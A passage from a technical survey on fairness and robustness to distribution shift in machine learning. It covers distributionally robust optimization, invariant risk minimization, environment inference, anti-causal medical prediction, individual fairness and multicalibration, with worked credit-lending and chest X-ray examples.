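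Their robust versions use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the records in one dataset would have to change to match another. The distance gives separate weights to changes in a person's inputs, age group and outcome. Training minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Unlike Group DRO, this method accounts for changes within groups.

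The main fairness measure is the difference in the average logarithm of predicted risk between younger and older people who defaulted, so it measures separation. The combined robust and fair version reduced this difference from 0.219 to 0.088 on the German data and from 0.197 to 0.001 on the Taiwanese data. AUC hardly changed on four datasets and rose from 0.642 to 0.710 on the fifth.

These near-zero gaps are weak evidence of fairer decisions, because robust training draws all the scores closer together, which shrinks the measure whether or not decisions change. Suppose defaulters score 40% in one group and 20% in the other, a log difference of 0.69. If a new model lowers these scores to 12% and 11% and ranks everyone in the same order, the difference falls to 0.09. A lender that refuses the riskiest fifth of applicants would still refuse the same people. Casas and colleagues acknowledge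 that the measure favours regularized models and warn that such measures could mislead a regulator.

No version was consistently best on their second measure, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. One problem with this measure is that it depends on the lender's cut-off. Another is that it adds the two gaps before removing the sign, so gaps of +10 and −10 points cancel out.

The samples were also small. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of records, and the work could not be spread across processors, so the researchers cut the four larger datasets to 5,000 records each. In one of them, young defaulters made up about 0.1% of the data, which is roughly five people, or one in each of the five test sets.

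Casas and colleagues also changed the share of younger applicants in the training data. The robust models' fairness measures varied less, but the researchers judged that there was not enough evidence to conclude that such changes harm robust models significantly less.

The table shows why the two studies do not contradict each other.

| | Gardner and colleagues | Casas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
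| Models compared | Trees, neural networks and others | Five versions of logistic regression |
| Largest dataset used | 499,350 records | 5,000 records |
| Main group measure | Lowest accuracy in any of four groups | Gaps between younger and older applicants |
| Result for DRO | No better than tree ensembles | Smaller score gaps at similar AUC |

For a lender that must use logistic regression, the Casas study shows that a robust objective changes the scores but may not change the decisions. A lender that can choose its model has stronger evidence for trying a tree ensemble first. The study did not include tree ensembles, so it does not show whether robust logistic regression would serve younger applicants better than an ordinary tree ensemble.

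### When balancing the groups helps

Newer research has tried to predict when a group's share of the training data matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of training records fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits.

The effect of leaving a group out of training varied widely. A chest X-ray model worked equally well for older patients whether or not its final training included any of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. Three common explanations did not predict the difference: how rare a group was in the original training data, how badly the model served it at first, and how unevenly its outcomes were split.

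How differently the model represented the two groups did predict it. Alloula and colleagues compared the model's internal summaries of people with the same true outcome, so a small difference means that the summaries nearly satisfy separation. For example, a model trained to sort only red digits into odd and even also works on green ones, because it can ignore colour. But a model trained only on digits up to 5 does badly on higher ones, because it has to use their shape.

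They also proved a limit for a special case. Take two classifiers built on the same fixed summaries but trained with different group shares. If the total variation distance between the groups' summaries is at most ε for each outcome, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

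The pattern held for two large pretrained X-ray models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points. A hospital with a limited budget could measure these distances before deciding which images to collect. However, estimates for very small groups tend to be too high. Alloula and colleagues also warn against using such results as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized people.

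Even when group shares matter, they need not be equal. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the accuracy of a simplified model for 117,649 mixtures of four groups. The balanced mixture had an average group accuracy of 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. Accuracy changes gradually with the proportions, so many unequal mixtures do almost as well as the balanced one.

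Pan and colleagues use the slope of this accuracy to choose which group to add next. On one badly skewed version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with ordinary oversampling and 54.1% with oversampling towards their recommended mixture. Their undersampling results are harder to interpret because the reported average across groups (77.7%) is lower than the reported worst-group accuracy (83.7%), which is impossible. The method has been tested only on images and text, and it needs an estimate of how easily a model can recognize each attribute.

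### Tabular foundation models

Since Gardner's study, tabular foundation models have become competitive with tree ensembles. Developers train such a model in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A lender then supplies its past records, and the model predicts a new applicant's outcome from the records it scores as most relevant, without further training.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) found that a better model alone did little for the worst-served group. Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 46.0% for XGBoost and 47.9% for TabPFN-3, a leading foundation model.

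They then adapted TabPFN-3 with Group DRO. Their method needs no group labels because it clusters people who have the same outcome and similar representations in the model, then treats each cluster as a group. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total), which control how much attention weight each past record receives. In a simulation, records from the same group received only 23% of the attention weight for members of minority groups before adaptation and 56% afterward.

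Average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose to 72.6%. On data about credit card defaults, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 60.4%. The gains were smaller in predicting income from census records, where it rose from 66.8% to 71.1% within states. Adaptation took about 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The study partly separates the effect of the model from the effect of the training objective, which Gardner's study could not do. GEORGE, an older method, also applies Group DRO to inferred clusters, but its network is not pretrained in this way.

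| Average worst-group accuracy | Ordinary objective | Group DRO with inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 44.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3 | 47.9% | 72.6% |

The training objective made the larger difference in Kim and colleagues' study, which appears to contradict Gardner and colleagues. The main reason may be that the studies define groups differently. Gardner and colleagues combine attributes such as age and sex, so each group contains both defaulters and repayers. Kim and colleagues pair each attribute with the outcome, so one group might be men who default. Their worst-group accuracy therefore reflects how well a model detects a rare outcome, which makes it closer to equalized odds.

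A lender can raise worst-group accuracy without learning anything new about its applicants, by lowering the cut-off for predicting default. Suppose a model correctly identifies 30% of defaulters and 98% of repayers in every group. With a lower cut-off, it might identify 60% of defaulters and 80% of repayers. Worst-group accuracy doubles, but if 20% of people default, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 76%. Changing the cut-off may explain part of the gain from Group DRO, but probably not all of it, because the adapted TabPFN-3 also had higher accuracy averaged over the groups (79.3% against 73.8%). Before adopting the method, a lender should compare it with XGBoost at an adjusted cut-off.

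### Choosing between data, weights and models

A few retraining runs can show which remedy suits a particular group. The tester should judge each one on records held out of training.

| Check | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Train a tuned tree ensemble and a tabular foundation model on the same records | The group's error falls | Use the better model |
| Retrain with half of the group's records | The group's error rises | Collect more records from the group |
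| Retrain with the group's records counted 2, 5 and 10 times | The group's error falls | Reweight, or use Group DRO |
| All three | The group's error barely changes | Look for new inputs, and check the recorded outcome |

The better model comes first because it is easy to try and may help every group. More data comes next if adding records for the group still reduces its error. Reweighting comes last because it often moves errors from one group to another, but it can help while more data is being collected. A lender, for example, may wait years for the outcomes of new loans. The last row describes the mortgage applicants Blattner and Nelson studied. Neither separate models nor reweighting closed the gap for them.

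Suppose the lender with 9,500 and 500 records switches to a tree ensemble, which has an error rate of 7% in the large group and 21% in the small one. With only 250 records from the small group, that group's error is 24%, so doubling its records to 500 removes 3 percentage points. Doubling them again would probably remove somewhat less. Reweighting the data by counting each of the 500 records five times lowers the small group's error to 20% but raises the large group's to 9%. Among the next 10,000 applicants, if the groups keep their shares, reweighting would prevent 5 mistakes in the small group and cause 190 in the large one. Group DRO would still select the reweighted model, because its objective depends only on the worst group's error, which falls from 21% to 20%.

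## Learning predictors that hold across groups and sites

Reweighting changes how much each group counts in training, but it doesn't control which inputs the model relies on. Another approach is to train the model to rely only on relations that hold in every group or at every site. Suppose a lender works in two regions. Heavy debt raises the risk of default equally in both, while applying late at night goes with more defaults in one region and fewer in the other. A model that uses only debt is more likely to predict well in a third region, where nobody knows how late applications relate to default. Researchers call such a model invariant, and they call the sources of its training data environments.

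### Penalties for relying on what varies

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a summary of the inputs that carries the same risk in every environment. The practical version, as Creager and colleagues describe it, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = sum over environments of (Rₑ + λ|gₑ|),

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope gₑ measures how the loss in that environment changes when all the model's scores grow slightly in proportion. If it isn't zero, scaling the scores up or down would improve predictions there.

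Suppose a model gives everyone a 20% chance of default, but 10% default in one region and 30% in the other. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to rescaling the scores is 2 × 0.2 × (0.2 − p) in a region with default rate p, which is +0.04 in the first region and −0.04 in the second. If the regions are equal in size, the slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not rescale the scores. IRM penalizes the slope in each region, which pushes the model towards inputs for which the same score suits both regions. When the environments are groups of people, the same penalty pushes the model towards sufficiency.

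The penalty is an incomplete test of sufficiency because it uses only one number per group. Suppose half of a group has a score of 20% and a true risk of 10%, and the other half has a score of 40% and a true risk of 45%. The errors cancel when weighted by score (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 × 0.05), so the penalty is zero although both scores are wrong. A tester still needs to compare scores with outcomes at each level of risk.

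Risk extrapolation (REx) is instead designed to equalize loss across environments. One version penalizes the variance of the losses. This can conflict with accuracy when some groups are harder to predict. In the earlier example with two risk bands, even the best possible model was wrong about 16% of group A and 31% of group B, so equalizing the error rates would require making more mistakes in A. The best model's scores would satisfy IRM, because each band has the same risk in both groups.

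Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are designed to remove information about the environment. A second network learns to predict each record's environment from the main network's representation, while the main network learns to predict the outcome and make the second network's predictions fail. If this works and the environments are groups of people, the main network's scores do not depend on group, which is demographic parity. That limits accuracy when outcome rates differ between groups. If 10% of people in one group default and 30% in another do, a model that predicts default for 20% of each group must be wrong about at least 10% of the people in each.

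The class-conditional form of DANN avoids this limit. It is trained for separation instead, so the model can still predict more defaults in the group where default is more common.

### Inferring the environments

These methods need environment labels, which a lender may not have. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method that Creager and colleagues propose, creates them in three steps:

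1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training records into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on those environments with IRM, Group DRO or a similar method.

For example, if the reference model relies on the background in the photographs of birds on land and water, the most revealing split puts birds on their usual background in one environment and the rest in the other. Water then indicates a waterbird in one environment and a landbird in the other, so a model that must work in both cannot rely on the background. EIIL with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with the true group labels.

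Inferred environments can work better than those supplied with a dataset. Creager and colleagues used coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually predicted the wrong one in the test. Between the two supplied environments, the chance that a given colour had a given label differed by only 10 percentage points. The best split makes that difference 100 points, a much stronger signal that colour is unreliable. Test accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary training, 65.5% with IRM on the supplied environments and 68.4% with EIIL. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels, so even a model that recognised every digit would reach only 75%.

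### Tests with reversed correlations

For a fairness test, Creager and colleagues resampled 48,842 US census records from 1994 to make a dataset called Adult-Confounded. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the original training data, 31% of non-Black men, 19% of Black men, 11% of non-Black women and 6% of Black women earned more than that. In the resampled training data, 94% of both groups of men and 6% of both groups of women did. In the test data, 6% of the men and 94% of the women did.

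Test accuracy was 31.1% for ordinary training and 61.3% for adversarial reweighting, in which a second model learns to give more weight to records with high losses. EIIL reached 78.8%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried 20 configurations of each method on the test data and kept the best.

Another set of runs separated the effect of the inferred environments from that of the penalty.

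| Training method | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on reversed test data |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with random environments | 94.7% | 17.6% |
| Inferred environments without the IRM penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| EIIL | 68.7% | 79.8% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred environments, even without the penalty. Training weights the two environments equally regardless of size, so people who do not fit the main pattern count for more.

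A reversed test favours invariance because a model that relies on the shortcut gets most of its predictions wrong. Someone who guessed income from sex alone would be right about 94% of people in the training data and 6% in the test data. Correlations rarely reverse so completely in practice. Suppose a share t of new applicants came from the reversed population and the rest from the original one. Based on the table, accuracy would be 94.7 − 77.1t percent for the model with random environments and 68.7 + 11.1t percent for EIIL. EIIL would be more accurate only if t exceeded about 29%. The comparison is rough because training accuracy tends to overstate accuracy on new data, but it shows how large a shift has to be before invariance improves average accuracy.

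Ordinary models for detecting toxic internet comments do badly on comments that mention certain identities. EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy on this task, from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. Group DRO, trained with identity labels, reached 69.8% in the worst group.

However, EIIL had not discovered those identities. The reference model that gave the best validation results was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its mistakes were all the comments of one class, so splitting the data by its mistakes separated toxic comments from the rest. The gain came from balancing the two classes, which a developer could do without inferring environments.

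### When environment inference fails

EIIL depends on the reference model using a spurious feature, which is colour in the coloured digits. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels to control whether an ordinary model learns colour or shape. When they flipped more than 20%, colour predicted the labels better than shape did, so the reference model used colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments. When they flipped less than 10%, the reference model used shape, and EIIL failed because the inferred environments trained the new model not to rely on shape.

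The same problem would arise with a good credit model. Suppose a lender's model predicts default risks of 10% and 40%, and these match the actual default rates in every group. Creager and colleagues show that one way to maximize the penalty is to split people by outcome, which here means putting defaulters in one environment and repayers in the other. The default rate is then 100% in one and 0% in the other, so no summary of the inputs can correspond to the same risk in both. The lender learns nothing from this split about how the model treats different groups. Before using EIIL, a lender needs independent evidence that its model relies on a shortcut, such as poor results on data with the kind of shift the lender expects.

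### When the outcome causes the inputs

In some medical tasks, a fairness criterion and a form of robustness are nearly the same. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) study cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes changes in a chest X-ray. The patient's sex also affects the image. Sex and pneumonia may be correlated in the records, for instance because of how a hospital selected patients, but neither causes the other.

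They ask when a model's average loss stays the same if this correlation changes, while the overall rate of pneumonia and the images for each combination of sex and diagnosis do not. The average loss is

R = sum over diagnoses y of P(y) × [P(woman given y) × R(woman, y) + P(man given y) × R(man, y)].

Separation makes the losses for women and men with the same diagnosis equal, so changing the shares of women and men does not change the total loss. For error rates of yes-or-no decisions, the formula also implies the reverse, that if the total stays the same for all shares, women and men with the same diagnosis must have the same error rate, a condition called equalized odds.

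Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a model misses 20% of the sick and raises false alarms for 10% of the healthy in both sexes. Its error rate is 13% whatever the mix of men and women. A second model uses sex as a shortcut, having been trained at a hospital where women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. It misses 5% of sick women and 45% of sick men, and raises false alarms for 30% of healthy women and 3% of healthy men. Its error rate is 6.7% at that hospital but 31.4% at one where women make up 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The first model satisfies separation, meaning that its miss and false-alarm rates are the same for both sexes, so it is less accurate than the second at the training hospital but more accurate at the other.

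A loss that stays constant under the shift can still be high, but Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best model with a constant loss satisfies separation. Requiring separation therefore need not reduce any performance that would hold under the shift. The proof assumes that a model can isolate the part of the image that depends only on the disease. Makar and D'Amour give heart conditions as an exception, because the same condition can look very different on a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's.

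Demographic parity conflicts with this kind of robustness. In the training hospital above, 79% of women and 5% of men have pneumonia, so a model that detects the disease equally well in both sexes must flag a far larger share of women. To flag equal shares, it would have to flag men more readily than women with the same evidence of disease.

The conclusion depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Makar and D'Amour cite earlier work showing that demographic parity can be compatible with a related form of robustness when the inputs cause the outcome. Credit risk is often closer to that case, since low income can cause default, so a lender cannot simply adopt the rule for X-rays.

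### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients with pneumonia or no abnormal findings. In their training set, as above, 30% of patients were sick, and women made up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The six test sets kept the 30% share of sick patients but varied the link between sex and pneumonia.

The experiment compared ordinary training with three penalties on differences between the model's representations of women and men. The first penalty compares women and men with the same diagnosis, which enforces separation directly. The second compares all women with all men, which enforces demographic parity. The third makes the same comparison after weighting patients so that sex and pneumonia are unrelated, which means each man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times.

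| Training | Highest minus lowest loss across test sets | Score gap between sexes, same diagnosis | Score gap between sexes, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Separation penalty | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The weighted penalty came from robustness research, yet it achieved better separation than the penalty designed to enforce separation. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples. The model trained on batches of 64 images, which would contain about 17 sick women and two sick men on average, so comparing the two groups directly was very noisy. Makar and D'Amour advise developers to compare the separation penalty on training and validation data, and to consider the weighted version if the values differ widely.

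The table is weaker evidence against demographic parity. The model trained with the demographic parity penalty was nearly as robust as the one trained with the weighted penalty, and the difference of 0.04 is smaller than the weighted model's reported standard deviation of 0.045.

The weighted model may also be robust partly because its scores hardly vary. In this dataset, 79% of women and 5% of men are sick, so if a model satisfies separation, the average score gap between women and men should be about 75% of the gap between sick and healthy patients. A gap of 0.06 between the sexes therefore means that sick patients scored only about 0.08 higher than healthy ones on average. Such a model may still rank patients usefully, but a hospital would have to recalibrate its scores before using them as risk estimates.

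### Results on real shifts

Invariance methods have rarely beaten ordinary training on real hospital data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, including IRM, REx and Group DRO. They trained chest X-ray models on two American datasets and tested them on one from a hospital outside the United States.

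For detecting pneumonia, AUC was 0.718 with ordinary training, 0.711 with IRM and 0.719 with REx. CORAL, which aligns the averages and correlations of a model's representations across hospitals, did best of the invariance methods at 0.756. But on a task covering eight diagnoses, CORAL did slightly worse than ordinary training (0.855 against 0.862). Ordinary training on the target hospital's own records reached 0.841 for pneumonia, a much larger gain than any invariance method gave.

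Two larger benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues summarize had similar results. DomainBed compared 15 methods on seven image datasets, and none consistently did significantly better than ordinary training. WILDS tested IRM and CORAL on seven real-world datasets. Neither did better than ordinary training on any of them, and both lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy in identifying tumours.

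Even an artificial shortcut was hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues gave a model for predicting deaths in intensive care an extra input that matched the outcome for about 90% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the test region. AUC in the test region was 0.305 with ordinary training, 0.347 with IRM and 0.400 with the best method, compared with 0.879 for an ordinary model without the extra input. The choice of validation data mattered more than the training method. Choosing among ordinarily trained models by their results in another region, where the input matched the outcome half the time, raised AUC to 0.678.

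The invariance methods also failed to make the models fairer without reducing performance. Zhang and colleagues selected intensive-care patients so that death was much more common among men in the three training regions and among women in the test region. No method improved both overall performance and the gap between the sexes in the share of deaths it detected. This result is consistent with the link between IRM and sufficiency, which holds when the groups are the environments. Here the environments were regions, and sex was correlated with death in the same direction in all three training regions, so a model could rely on sex and still do well in each of them.

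Adding each patient's sex as an input lowered AUC with ordinary training from 0.766 to 0.652. Using group membership as an input can restore sufficiency when the relation between group and outcome stays the same, but it makes a model more vulnerable when that relation changes.

### Why removing information often hurts

Jones and colleagues prove a limit on methods that, like DANN, remove all information about group from a model's representation. They call such a method effective if it removes group information that a well-trained ordinary model would have used, and harmless if what remains predicts the outcome in deployment as well as all the inputs would. A method can be effective only if group information helps predict the outcome in the training data, and harmless only if that information does not help in deployment. It cannot be both if the training and deployment data have the same distribution.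 A benchmark that randomly splits one dataset into training and test records can therefore show a benefit from the method only by chance.

Their 660 training runs on five medical image datasets were consistent with the proof. When training and test data had the same distribution, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it. The researchers then biased one group's training data by dropping cases, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped the affected group only when the bias was in the images and the model could easily distinguish the groups. Removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when they were hard to distinguish, perhaps because the features that identified the group also helped to identify the disease.

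When the bias made the disease rarer in one group's training data, removing group information brought little benefit and generally lowered accuracy. This fits Makar and D'Amour's result, because removing all group information enforces demographic parity, which conflicts with robustness to changes in the link between group and disease.

Invariance methods also need training environments that differ in relevant ways. In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) treat both groups and sites as environments, and prove that their method can give scores the same meaning even in environments absent from the training data. Their guarantee requires that any feature whose relation to the outcome will change in some future environment already behaves differently across the training environments. If two hospitals use the same X-ray machine, comparing their data cannot reveal that a model relies on marks left by that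 machine. Similarly, a lender with data from two similar regions cannot solve this problem by collecting more records from either one.

The most recent results are better but come from narrower tests. *ProME* infers environments from the model while it is still training, instead of from a separate reference model. It then freezes the representation and refits the last layer on validation data, weighting the groups equally. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The main comparison took the earlier methods' results from their original papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain. Training the representation requires no group labels, but refitting the last layer and choosing the final model do. A lender that cannot record its applicants' race could not do either step for racial groups.

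## Using fairness methods to withstand distribution shift

Most of the training methods described so far came from robustness research. Some fairness methods can also help a model withstand distribution shift, each under its own conditions. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions. Multicalibration requires accurate average predictions in many overlapping groups, and group fairness constraints require equal error rates across groups.

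### Similar predictions for similar people

A model is individually fair if its predictions for any two people never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between those people. The developer chooses how to measure that distance. For a model that predicts occupations from biographies, the developer might ignore names and pronouns and count only differences in education and work.

Mukherjee and colleagues study a smoothness penalty that pushes a model towards this requirement. For n people, the penalty is

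(1/n²) × sum over pairs of K(x, x′) × [f(x) − f(x′)]²,

where f(x) is the prediction for someone with inputs x, and K(x, x′) is the similarity of two people. Suppose two biographies have a similarity of 0.9, and the model gives one an 80% chance and the other a 40% chance of describing an attorney. The pair adds 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.144 to the sum. If their similarity were 0.1, the same gap would add only 0.016. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty.

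The penalty does not use outcomes, so the pairs can include people from a new population whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Each newcomer's prediction then depends partly on the predictions for similar people in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues use this to prove that

error in the new population ≤ a × (error in the training population + λ × the model's penalty) + b × the true risks' penalty.

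Here error means distance from the true risks, and the true risks' penalty is what a model with perfect predictions would incur. The proof has three main conditions:

- The same inputs carry the same risk in both populations, which is covariate shift.
- Every newcomer resembles someone in the training data, directly or through a chain of similar people.
- The loss has a suitable shape, as squared error does.

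The bound is useful only if people whom the developer treats as similar also have nearly equal true risks. Suppose two applicants differ only in their group, but 10% of such applicants default in one group and 20% in the other. If the developer treats these applicants as similar, the penalty pulls accurate predictions together and makes them less accurate.

An applicant unlike anyone in the records has no chain to the training data, so the bound does not apply. The constants a and b also grow when there are few newcomers. They depend on 1 + (training records / newcomers), which is 2 for equal numbers but 20 for 9,500 training records and 500 newcomers. If the relation between inputs and outcome changes too, the bound gains a term for the size of that change, and the penalty cannot reduce that term.

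### Changing a name or a pronoun

In a common test of individual fairness, a tester changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. For example, the tester might replace "he" with "she" in a biography, or "gay" with "straight" in a comment that a model checks for toxicity. Prediction consistency is the share of cases in which the prediction does not change. The test doesn't require outcome data, so a tester can run it on a new population immediately.

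The result can also put an upper limit on the effect of a shift. Suppose the biographies of male and female attorneys differed only in names and pronouns, and swapping these changed 6% of the predictions. The error rates for men and women could then differ by at most 6 points. If women's share of attorneys rose from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate for attorneys could rise by at most 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points.

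Real biographies also differ in ways that the swap doesn't change, such as the schools people attended. A model that predicts the same occupation for everyone would also pass the test perfectly.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ordinary training with four individual fairness methods. GLIF uses the smoothness penalty and needs unlabelled records from the new population. SenSeI penalizes the largest change in prediction that can result from changing the input by a small fair distance. SenSR trains on the altered inputs that raise the loss most, and CLP penalizes differences between the predictions for original and altered texts.

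In the table, worst-gender accuracy is the lower of the two genders' accuracies in each occupation, averaged over occupations. Non-toxic accuracy is the share of non-toxic comments that the model classifies correctly, averaged over groups of comments that mention different identities. Balanced accuracy gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight.

| Method | Biographies: worst-gender accuracy | Biographies: consistency | Comments: non-toxic accuracy | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency |
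|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 94.2% | 75.0% | 80.7% | 62.1% |
| GLIF | 77.6% | 98.8% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 84.4% |
| SenSeI | 80.2% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| SenSR | 80.2% | 97.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| CLP | 79.9% | 97.4% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 76.3% |

SenSeI, SenSR and CLP raised worst-gender accuracy by 2.0 to 2.3 points, with almost no change in balanced accuracy on the biographies. GLIF had the highest consistency on both tasks, but its worst-gender accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training. A model can therefore pass the pronoun test more often without making better predictions for the worse-served gender.

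The gains on comments are harder to interpret. A model can recognize more non-toxic comments simply by labeling fewer comments toxic. This probably explains part of GLIF's 9.5-point gain, because its balanced accuracy fell by 10.2 points. GLIF's non-toxic accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

### Using robustness methods for individual fairness

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether robustness methods improve individual fairness. They treated men's and women's biographies as two environments, and did the same for comments with and without identity words. They trained models to represent both environments in each pair alike.

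The robustness methods improved consistency only slightly. On biographies, it rose from 94.2% to 94.8% with DANN and to 95.5% with the best robustness method, compared with 97.7% for SenSeI. On comments, it rose from 62.1% to 62.8% with DANN and to 65.4% with the best robustness method, compared with 77.3% for SenSeI. However, the robustness methods are easier to set up because they need only a way to divide the data, not a measure of similarity between people.

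Matching two groups' distributions does not ensure that similar individuals get the same prediction. Suppose half of men and half of women have long credit histories, and a lender approves men with long histories and women with short ones. The lender approves 50% of each sex, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that matching works in a simpler case. They assume that group membership adds a fixed amount to the inputs, and that the relevant traits have the same distribution in both groups. Any linear summary of the inputs that has the same distribution in both groups must then ignore the added amount. The biographies they use do not fit this case well, because most of the nurses are women and most of the attorneys are men.

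### Accurate averages in overlapping groups

Multicalibration addresses a different problem, where prediction errors that cancel out across groups in the training population stop cancelling when the mix of groups changes. Suppose a lender's records contain two groups of equal size. The default rate is 5 percentage points higher than predicted in the first group and 5 points lower in the second, so the average prediction is right. If the first group grows to 80% of applicants, the average default rate will be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points higher than predicted.

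The general formula uses the residual r, the actual outcome minus the prediction. It also uses the density ratio w(X), which is how common certain inputs are in the new population divided by how common they are in the training population. Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same average residual in both populations. Hence

average residual in the new population = E[w(X) × r] = E[r] + Cov(w(X), r),

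where E is the average and Cov the covariance in the training population. The second step works because w(X) averages 1. In the example, w(X) is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the first group and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the second, which gives the same 3 points. If the residuals average zero and have no correlation with w(X), the shift causes no error in the average prediction.

A multiaccurate model has an average residual of zero in every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires this at every score within each group. Either requirement would make both groups' average residuals zero in the example, so the average residual would also be zero in any mixture of the two groups.

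In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) use this connection to estimate averages in populations that the model's developers have never seen. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates the density ratio for each new population and reweights the training records to match that population. Kim, Kern and colleagues instead train one model that any hospital or lender can apply to its own unlabelled records. In their theory and experiments, the model's estimates were competitive with propensity scoring's.

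Their training algorithm, MCBoost, repeatedly searches a chosen class of weightings for one under which the residuals do not average zero. It then corrects the predictions and searches again. The search does not have to include the exact density ratio. Since a residual for a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1 in size, any weighting c in the class satisfies

|E[w(X) × r]| ≤ |E[c(X) × r]| + E|w(X) − c(X)|.

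If training reduces the first term on the right to 0.5 percentage points and the weighting differs from the true density ratio by 0.04 on average, the error is at most 4.5 points.

The developer's tolerance for the first term matters most for rare groups. Kim, Kern and colleagues use a definition that weights a group's average residual by the group's size. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, a group that makes up 5% of the training data can have an average residual of 10 points and still pass, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If this group grows to half of all applicants, it alone can add 5 points to the average error. So the developer should also check weightings in which a rare group has the largest share it might reach in use.

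### From averages to individual decisions

A lender could use an accurate average to forecast total defaults in a new market from the applicants' files alone, but not to decide whom to approve. A model that assigns every member of a group that group's default rate is multiaccurate for the listed groups, but it cannot distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones within a group.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that multicalibration can also make individual predictions nearly optimal under covariate shift. This requires a class of weightings rich enough to detect any useful pattern the model has missed. If a model has m distinct scores and its typical weighted calibration error is at most γ³/(16m), its squared error in the new population is within 3γ of the lowest possible.

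This requirement is far too strict to check with real data. For a model with ten scores, a guarantee of 0.03 requires γ = 0.01 and a calibration error of about 6 billionths. The theorem shows that the connection exists in principle, but it gives testers no usable limit on the error.

Other researchers have extended the approach to different estimates. *HappyMap* (2023) covers predictions and measures of uncertainty in unseen populations. *Multi-CATE* (2024) covers estimates of how much a treatment helps different patients. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which a multicalibrated model stays multicalibrated to some extent after a covariate shift.

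### When the relation between inputs and outcome changes

Covariate shift is a strong assumption for credit data, because a recession can change the risk of a given file. Wu and colleagues handle such outcome shifts by letting the weightings depend on the outcome as well as the inputs.

Suppose a lender pools equal numbers of applicants from two regions. Among applicants with a certain file, 10% default in the first region and 30% in the second, so a score of 20% is right for the pooled data. To make the pooled data resemble the first region, the lender would count each defaulter 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 times and each repayer 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 times. The weighted residual is then

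0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.8 × 1.125 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.10.

The score overstates the first region's risk by 10 points, so it fails the extended test. To pass, the model must rely on inputs that make each score correspond to the same risk in both regions. Wu and colleagues prove that the extended form of multicalibration is approximately equivalent to the invariance that IRM is designed to achieve.

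No useful model can pass the test under every possible weighting. For example, a weighting that keeps only defaulters would require the model to predict a 100% chance of default for all of them. The developer must therefore choose which shifts to prepare for, and preparing for more shifts generally means giving up information that helps in the training population.

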